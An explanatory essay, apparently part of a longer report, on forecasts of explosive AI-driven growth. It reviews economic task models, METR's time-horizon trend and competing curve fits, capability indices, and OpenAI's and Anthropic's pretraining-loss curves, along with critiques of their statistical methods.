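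They then simulated the future with both loops running. Φ measures the total strength of the feedback once machines have taken over almost every task, and its critical value is 1. If all machines improve at the pace typical of American business, Φ is 0.95. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, Φ is 2.06. Growth reaches 9.6% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

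The gap between 0.95 and 1 is too small to settle whether growth eventually blows up. When Φ is below 1, the long-run growth rate is Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1% a year, a Φ of 0.90 gives 9% a year and 0.95 gives 19%, while anything above 1 gives a blow-up. Jones and Tonetti's shortcut for calculating Φ from their data gives 0.98. These differences have little effect on the next few decades. In the slower scenario, a future in which machines eventually do everything looks the same for 75 years as one in which 3% of tasks always need people.

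For the faster scenario, Jones and Tonetti compare the simulation with the simple power law, setting ε to Φ − 1. With an initial growth rate of 4.2%, the power law blows up after 23 years. The simulation takes almost 40 years, because weak links delay the explosion even when the feedback is far above its critical value. The 4.2% is about twice the economy's trend growth of 2% a year, so growth in this scenario is already too fast in 2020, when the simulation starts.

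The measurements behind both scenarios are uncertain. In the main estimate for American business, machines' productivity at individual tasks rises 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If machines took over tasks at half the rate taken from ChatGPT's answers, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, revised version published in 2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of approaching explosive growth in American economic data and concluded that "the Singularity is not near". In his account, the crucial question is how easily information technology can replace other inputs. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a typical simulation sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital at 1.25 and improves capital by 10% a year. Growth then accelerates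 even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from this model:

- Capital replaces labour easily.
- Productivity growth rises.
- Capital receives a growing share of income.
- Capital grows faster than output.
- Computers and software make up a growing share of capital.
- More and more productivity growth escapes the official statistics.

The data contradicted four of them and supported two, the rising share of income going to capital and the rising share of information technology within capital. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* adds that information assets were only 6% or 7% of all capital, so even these trends pointed to a singularity many decades away.

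Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds others, including interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, two of its 12 indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. Real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild since the previous version. Output and productivity were growing at close to their usual rates. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

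The six positive indicators out of 12 are weaker evidence than they appear. An indicator counts as mild evidence if it reaches the top 20% of the values expected from its behaviour before 2020, and as strong evidence if it reaches the top 5%. If the 12 indicators were independent, chance alone would put two or three in the top 20%. The lab also calculates the expected values as if each trend had stopped in 2010, so an indicator can qualify just by continuing an old trend. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were rising long before modern AI.

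One of Nordhaus's failed predictions, that capital would grow faster than output, may not count against a singularity. The Stanford lab drops this test because each unit of capital would probably produce more and more in an economy driven by machines, and output would then outgrow capital.

National statistics would also give little warning of an explosion that began in a small industry. An industry that produces 0.5% of output and doubles every year adds half a percentage point to growth in the first year, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year, and about four points in the fourth. The tests are good evidence that AI had not transformed the economy by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about whether a loop inside AI research is close to its critical value.

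### How fast the remaining tasks disappear

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about growth to weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains will be delayed because machines must take over the vast majority of these tasks before growth accelerates. Davidson and colleagues reply that such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

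Both claims are consistent with the task model, and they differ largely over how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's version, as long as capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows by roughly 0.5% a year plus 1.43 times the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. At the historical takeover rate of 1.7% a year, growth is about 3%, before subtracting a small drag from other causes. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case from a talk by Jones. Growth of 30% would require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks every year, roughly 12 times the historical rate.

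Even that rate gives only exponential growth if it stays constant. For growth to keep accelerating, machines have to take over the remaining tasks at a rising rate, and output cannot become infinite while any essential task still needs people. AI that designs good robots could raise the rate quickly, since much of the remaining work is physical. AI might also make researchers better, but Aghion and colleagues point out that better researchers cannot change how many good ideas there are to find.

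## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can complete

An explosion that began inside AI research might take years to appear in national statistics, so forecasters also extrapolate direct measurements of what AI systems can do. They most often use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes with a given success rate. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Forecasters have fitted exponentials, hyperbolas and an S-curve to the same short record. Their predictions range from an infinite horizon in November 2025 to a ceiling of a few hours.

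### From human timings to a horizon

The non-profit evaluator METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025). The first version used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from seconds to a working day or more.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length, t. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

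p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, p is one half.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the online forum LessWrong. These horizons imply a b of about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

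A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than that. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since anybody could split the work up. The human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who already knew the code would often be quicker. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third and always failed another third.

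### A trend that sped up

From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found that an exponential curve fitted this period much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. When METR (2026) added more long tasks in January, the doubling time for the whole period stayed the same, but for models released since 2023 it was only 131 days, or a little over four months.

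*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a commentary on that update, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of the companies' computing power. Growth had not yet slowed in November 2026, when the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

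The length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months and later every four, but this acceleration need not lead to a finite-time blow-up. Growth may have switched once from a slower exponential to a faster one, as the world economy may have done in the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI compared several candidate curves and links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single improvement of that kind could raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

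### Where the tasks run out

METR's estimates became much less precise as AI systems' horizons approached the length of the longest tasks in the set. In November 2025, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a system completes nearly every task, the few it fails determine where the fitted curve crosses 50% success.

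METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) found in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent horizons by up to 20% but changed older ones less. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

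Short-range forecasts have also looked too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Less than two months later, the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6 prompted Cotra to write *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally but thought the January forecast already looked much too conservative.

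METR released a new set with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks in this set that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times are again estimates, as Faisal notes.

Errors in the human completion times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with those errors included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The small change in doubling times supports the estimate of the average speed of growth, but a blow-up date depends on how that speed is changing. The evidence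 about that change comes largely from the newest points, which have the widest error bars.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the easier range, a small improvement in a system lengthens its horizon a lot, which could look like acceleration in a fitted curve. But the best systems had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this can't explain the fast growth since then.

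### Doublings that keep getting shorter

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote most of the forecast behind it. In one method, they extrapolated the time horizon until it was long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply.

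They combined several possible curves. In one of them, each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed fraction δ less time than the doubling before. If the first takes D, the total time is

D + D(1 − δ) + D(1 − δ)² + … = D/δ

and the horizon is infinite by then. This is hyperbolic growth, with ε = −log₂(1 − δ). The table takes a first doubling time of six months. Its last column shows how long the horizon takes to grow from one hour to one month of work, or 167 hours.

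| Each doubling is shorter by | ε | Months until the horizon is infinite | Months from one hour to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.23 | 40 | 28 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 60 | 32 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 120 | 38 |
| 0 | 0 | never | 44 |

The forecast used 10% and gave this curve a weight of roughly 40% to 45%, about the same as the plain exponential. Lifland and Jurkovic had three main reasons. First, the trend seemed to have sped up in 2024. Second, longer tasks might need fewer and fewer new skills, so someone who can manage a one-month project has little to learn before managing a two-month one. Third, if people can carry out projects of any length, an AI that matches them must have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

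In June 2025 the physicist and blogger titotal published a long critique. The starting level does not appear in D/δ, so AI systems limited to one-second tasks today would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as systems that can do one-hour tasks. The starting level also has little effect on the dates of finite milestones, so the forecast makes little use of the measurements it starts from. With δ at 10%, starting at one second instead of one hour delays month-long tasks by only 20 months, compared with 71 months under exponential growth.

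Another objection in the critique is that the curve fits the past badly. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, earlier doublings must have taken longer. The 10% curve in the table, extended backwards from a horizon of one hour in early 2025, takes more than ten years to reach two seconds, roughly the level of GPT-2, but the real interval was six years.

Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, which moved its dates somewhat later, but he defended the super-exponential curve. The argument about human-level AI is a reason to expect the horizon to outgrow every exponential eventually, but not to think that the acceleration has already begun or that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last.

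The scenario's chart showed each doubling of the horizon taking 15% less time than the last. A reply to tdo pointed out that the chart's line for the 80% horizon reached four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was only 25 minutes. By the end of that year the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, and 80% horizons are several times shorter.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and two colleagues replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model at the end of 2025. In the new model, the horizon depends on effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Each doubling of the horizon can require a smaller multiple of effective compute than the last. The horizon can therefore still become infinite at a certain level of effective compute. The date depends on how fast companies reach that level, so the blow-up comes later if spending on chips slows. The first version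 put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old forecast, mainly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. A researcher at METR has since published a simplified version of the model, according to a progress report by METR (2026).

### Hyperbolas with dates from 2025 to 2027

Soon after the release of GPT-5, a contributor to LessWrong fitted hyperbolas directly to METR's data:

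H = C/(t* − t)^q

The contributor tried several values of q (again 1/ε), found the best blow-up date for each, and reported that the hyperbolas fitted better than an exponential. The total squared error was 0.209 with q = 2, compared with 1.29 for the exponential.

A reader who checked the code found that the comparison was invalid. The program had fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. A fit to logarithms keeps percentage errors small, so it can miss the longest horizons by hours and score badly when errors are measured in hours. When the reader fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential's error dropped to 0.107, about half that of the hyperbola. Fitting both to the logarithms also favoured the exponential. The post's author agreed and added a correction at the top.

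A separate weakness was that the blow-up dates depended mostly on the choice of q. The time left is q divided by the current growth rate. The data put that rate fairly reliably at about 1.84 a year, so each increase of one in q moved the blow-up about half a year later. In the original post, increasing q improved the fit to the data until q reached 40, which would put the blow-up in the late 2040s. The author preferred values up to 3, by analogy with physical systems and because an AI that could do month-long tasks would probably need only a few more months to do tasks of any length.

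The next table compares the curves with later measurements. The values for each hyperbola follow from two dates in the post, when the curve blows up and when it reaches one month of work. The exponential is the reader's corrected fit.

| Curve | ε | Blow-up date | Horizon in early February 2026 (hours) | Horizon on 20 November 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 1 | 6 November 2025 | infinite | infinite |
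| q = 2 | 0.5 | 6 May 2026 | 21 | infinite |
| q = 3 | 0.33 | 15 November 2026 | 10 | infinite |
| q = 4 | 0.25 | 29 May 2027 | 8 | 330 |
| q = 5 | 0.2 | 11 December 2027 | 7 | 120 |
| exponential | 0 | never | 6 | 24 |
| measured | | | 12 (5.3 to 66) | about 40 |

Three of the dates have passed. Thirteen days after the first, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. The third fell two days after the doomsday date von Foerster predicted.

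In February 2026 the q = 3 hyperbola was closer to the measured value than the exponential was, which was some reason to take it seriously then. By November every hyperbola in the table was too high and the exponential was too low, although this comparison is rough because the November measurement comes from a different set of tasks. A faster exponential, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months since GPT-5, would match the November value, as would a hyperbola with q well above 5, whose blow-up would still be years away.

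The reader had also tried a double exponential and an S-curve. Both seemed to fit the 2025 data as well as the exponential, although the double exponential implies much faster growth afterwards and the S-curve much slower growth.

### An S-curve that levelled off too early

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued for slower growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fitted curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared, and growth in hours slows after that point. METR had argued that the data showed no sign of slowing.

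The squared error of the S-curve was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison repeats the mistake in the LessWrong post, since METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons and Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizons themselves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable. The S-curve also has an extra parameter.

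A curve of this kind levels off at twice the height it has at its steepest point. The best horizons in June 2025 were between one and a half and two hours, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already reached about five hours in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 in the month the paper came out.

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, in which the horizon is the product of the underlying language model's ability and the gain from training it to reason. Each factor follows its own S-curve, with steepest points in November 2024 and June 2026. They prove that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, can look roughly exponential until the last one flattens. On this view, the exponential trend has depended on a new technology arriving whenever the gains from an old one level off, and it will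 end when no new one arrives.

The second model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November shows no sign of levelling off. Ge and colleagues could reply that a further breakthrough has arrived, which their account allows for, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against their account. They offered the curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast. METR considers S-curve forecasts fragile too, because early data barely constrain the ceiling.

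### Horizons relative to people

A fixed success rate of 50% may be the wrong standard, because people also fail more often at longer tasks. Another contributor to LessWrong proposed measuring the task length beyond which an AI's success rate falls below that of METR's human testers. This horizon was about 4.5 hours for GPT-5 and had been doubling every 1.9 months.

The relative horizon can also become infinite more easily. In METR's formula, the 50% horizon is infinite only if b is zero, which means that success does not fall at all as tasks get longer. The relative horizon is

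ln t = (b ln h − b′ ln h′)/(b − b′)

where b′ and h′ are the values for people. AI systems have been better than the human testers at short tasks but have got worse more quickly as tasks lengthen, so b has been larger than b′. Once the two slopes are equal, the denominator is zero and the AI is ahead at every length. The contributor fitted a hyperbola to this measure and expected the crossing in mid-2026.

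The measure is unstable near that point. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope almost matched the human one, the formula gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. When the contributor assumed that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon dropped to 36 minutes. Blow-up dates are similarly unstable when ε is close to zero. The forecast of when AI would outperform people on tasks of every length was more stable, moving from 2026 into 2027 with better human performance.

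METR considers its human success rates weak, because the testers had little incentive to persist. Extending the curve fitted to their results far beyond the tasks they attempted gives people a 3% chance of completing a month-long task. This extension is probably wrong, since people do complete month-long projects, but nobody has measured how reliably they do so. METR's data therefore don't directly support the claim in the *AI 2027* forecast that people have an unlimited horizon.

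### What an infinite horizon would mean

A system could have an infinite time horizon without infinite intelligence. Ord points out that it would only need to do the kinds of task in METR's set with perfect reliability, however long they were. Other systems could still be far more capable, solving harder problems or using much less computing power. Ord compares the infinite time horizon to an infinity that appeared at the event horizon in an early description of black holes. Physicists eventually showed that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates, and that nothing at the event horizon itself is infinite.

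A steady decline in an AI's error rate is enough to produce such an infinity. Suppose an AI makes fatal mistakes at random, at a constant rate per hour of human work in the task. Its 50% horizon is then 0.69 divided by that rate. If the rate falls in equal steps, from 0.3 mistakes an hour to 0.2, 0.1 and zero in successive years, the horizon goes from 2.3 hours to 3.5, 6.9 and infinity. This is an exact hyperbola with q = 1. If the error rate instead halved every year, the horizon would grow exponentially and never become infinite.

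Measuring progress by the error rate or a test score would remove the infinity, because these only have to reach zero or 100%, but using the logarithm of the horizon would not. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI has units that represent equal amounts of improvement, so claims that AI is improving exponentially have no firm meaning. Ord concludes more narrowly that time horizons are probably the wrong tool for detecting an intelligence explosion, because they can become infinite while other measures of intelligence stay finite. Time horizons also measure the length of tasks rather than the speed of research, so even an infinite horizon need not shorten the time it takes to build the next AI.

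Much of the work of AI research is unlike the tasks in METR's set, most of which a computer can mark automatically. For its November update, METR also asked AI systems to design new tests of AI for its own use. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best design, by Claude Opus 5.5, came close to the required standard, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

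The gap also appears in the companies' internal data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their staff give to AI. At 80% success, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart implied.

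Naam's ratios are less certain than they look, because the METR side of the comparison is converted from scores on other tests and some of the tasks that employees assigned may have been impossible. Both problems could inflate a ratio of 33, but it is harder to see how they would explain the slower growth. If the horizon on real research tasks does grow more slowly, the horizon on METR's tasks could become infinite while AI still needed people for much of the research that improves it.

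## Capability indices and pretraining loss

Time horizons depend on one organisation's set of tasks, so a speed-up in them could come from something peculiar to those tasks. Capability indices, which combine scores from many tests, give a broader record. Since November 2026 there has also been a record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Most of these measures show progress speeding up at some point since 2024, but the date differs between them.

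### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated, using four measures: its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a set of problems that a model must solve by submitting working code.

An index has to put easy and hard questions on one scale. For mathematics, Epoch AI used

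p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Cunningham and colleagues equate one ECI point with algorithms about 15% more efficient, so the index behaves roughly like a logarithm, and a straight line in it means exponential growth underneath.

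Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, two separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves that accelerate. The most extreme was a hyperbola,

y = a + b/(t0 − t)

which becomes infinite at t0. For a logarithmic measure this is a very violent blow-up. If some underlying quantity A follows the power law with a positive ε, its logarithm rises far more gradually, as −q ln(t* − t). None of the eight curves has that form, so the test says little about ordinary hyperbolic growth.

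A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later data, then added one observation to the fitting data and repeated this. The main score was the error over the following six months. Epoch AI also removed observations to see whether the best-scoring curve changed.

Three of the four measures had accelerated. Across those three, a pair of straight lines fit best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. But several accelerating curves fit each individual measure about as well, so it was unclear from the data how fast progress was speeding up.

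A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

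The winning pair of lines describes a step from one exponential to a faster one, but a blow-up can produce the same average growth rates. Epoch AI separately found that the best ECI score grew 90% faster in the two years from about April 2024 than in the two years before. If the underlying quantity had followed a single power law over all four years, it would become infinite around September 2027. A speed-up of 40%, the figure Epoch AI found for time horizons, would put the date in 2030. These dates deserve little weight, because any increase in average growth from one period to the next would produce a blow-up date.

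### A blow-up date from counting papers

In February 2026 Cam Pedersen published *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking post with a countdown precise to the millisecond. Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five measures: scores on a general knowledge test, the amount of text a dollar buys from an AI model, the gaps between major releases, the share of code that an AI assistant writes, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. The hyperbolas had separate heights and scales but shared one blow-up date, ts.

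The best shared date was infinitely far away. The reason is that a straight line is the limit of a hyperbola:

k/(ts − t) = (k/ts)(1 + t/ts + t²/ts² + …)

If k grows in proportion to ts², the slope stays the same while the curvature shrinks towards zero. For data with no upward curvature, each later blow-up date therefore fits at least as well as the one before. A fitting program will return the latest date in its search range, and a careless analyst could publish that date as a forecast.

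Pedersen looked for a measure whose fit was best at some finite date. Only the count of papers qualified, and its best fit was at a Tuesday in 2034. Without that count, the date moved back to the edge of the search range. A reader later found errors in three of the test scores, but correcting them did not change the date because the test scores had never affected it.

Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The claim about excitement is plausible, but Pedersen overlooked the scale used to measure improvement. The fit used the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar, so a straight line means exponential improvement. The test scores were also nearing 100%, where no acceleration could show. Choosing a measure because it has a best-fit date for blow-up makes such a date easy to find, since random noise will bend some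 series upwards. The error range on the final date does not account for that choice.

### How pretraining loss works

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the model's loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

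The loss can't reach zero on ordinary text, because even a perfect predictor could not know which of several reasonable words a writer would choose. The usual scaling law is

L = F + bC^(−α)

where L is the loss, F is the floor, C is effective compute, and b and α are positive constants. Suppose α is 0.15 and effective compute grows tenfold every year. Each year then removes 29% of the remaining distance to the floor. A model 0.30 above it would improve by 0.088 in the first year, 0.062 in the second and 0.044 in the third. Exponential growth in compute thus gives a steadily slowing decline in loss.

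A blow-up would look different, though not always in the way one might expect. If effective compute follows the power law and becomes infinite at t*, the distance to the floor shrinks as

(t* − t)^(α/ε)

so the loss reaches the floor on the blow-up date. If ε is larger than α, the decline gets steeper all the way down. If the two are equal, it is a straight line. But if ε is smaller than α, the loss flattens out as it approaches the floor, even though effective compute is about to become infinite. A slowing decline in loss would therefore not rule out a blow-up, and an accelerating one need not mean that a blow-up has begun.

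### OpenAI's seven-fold break

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that loss is the best single guide to AI progress and published the company's loss measurements for its models. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which the models had not seen in training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

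*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to the loss record. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's later range for this speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

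The standard scaling law would have predicted slowing gains, so something changed. But a linear decline of 0.156 a year can't last long. From 0.76, it would reach zero in less than five years, and it must end sooner because the floor is above zero. Two straight lines also can't show whether the decline is still getting steeper.

The ratio of seven reflects the slow years as much as the fast ones. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had a lower loss, about the same as that of the later GPT-5.5. The loss had earlier fallen by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in no more than about a year. From GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, it fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. The fast progress in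 2026 therefore looks partly like a recovery from a stall.

Some of the break might come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits it had little test text. Its author doubts this but raises another possible problem. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and the published figures may not correct for it. If the new method needed 5% fewer tokens for the same text, each token would be harder to predict, and a loss of 0.904 would equal 0.859 under the old method. This would hide some progress between 2023 and 2024. Correcting for it would make the break smaller but would not remove the steep fall in 2026, two years after the change.

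The measured loss also depends on the choice of test text. If a company trains on more code, its models will predict code better, whether or not they have improved at anything else. METR's two lines don't show whether a gain comes from this or from a general advance.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered two weeks later with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve covers models from the first Claude in 2023 to three unreleased ones from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors. Each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable.

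Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading of the new curve, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. One would expect this if a large part of OpenAI's break was a recovery.

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits to loss and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. The first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the evidence, with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

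| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability index rose by 22 points while pretraining loss barely changed. Of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored lower on the index than o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

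Kaplan's second objection is that companies can shift the figure by changing how they train the model or format the test. His third is that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods. These points concern regulation more than forecasting, but companies' ability to shift the figure also affects any date calculated from a loss curve.

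The trends in the two kinds of measure also broke at different times, which is a further problem for anyone looking for a blow-up. The ECI sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat. The trend in OpenAI's loss broke in February 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and that OpenAI's progress has shifted between this skill and better pretraining. If both measures reflected one quantity heading for infinity, they should point to the same blow-up date, because a smooth change of scale would not move that date. The separate breaks look more like a series of improvements.

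### More compute, saved-up research or AI's own help

More computing power is one ordinary cause of a faster decline in loss. If it was the cause in 2026, the decline should follow the scaling law again and slow in 2027 unless spending accelerates further. This explanation seems unlikely for Anthropic. 机器之心 quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that training most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations each, in many cases far less. Better data may have mattered more. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) found in small experiments covering 2019 to 2025 that newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments used at most 10^19 operations, so the proportions may differ for models trained with millions of times as many.

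In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong contributor gw (2026) offers a more specific explanation for OpenAI. gw notes that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to METR's break. OpenAI could then have trained several larger models in quick succession on computing power it already had. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. It fits the flat years well, and if it is right, the steep decline will end when the saved-up research and spare capacity run out.

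The explanation most relevant to a blow-up is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that AECI rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's help was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. The public version omits most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including its reasons for attributing the continued pace to AI.

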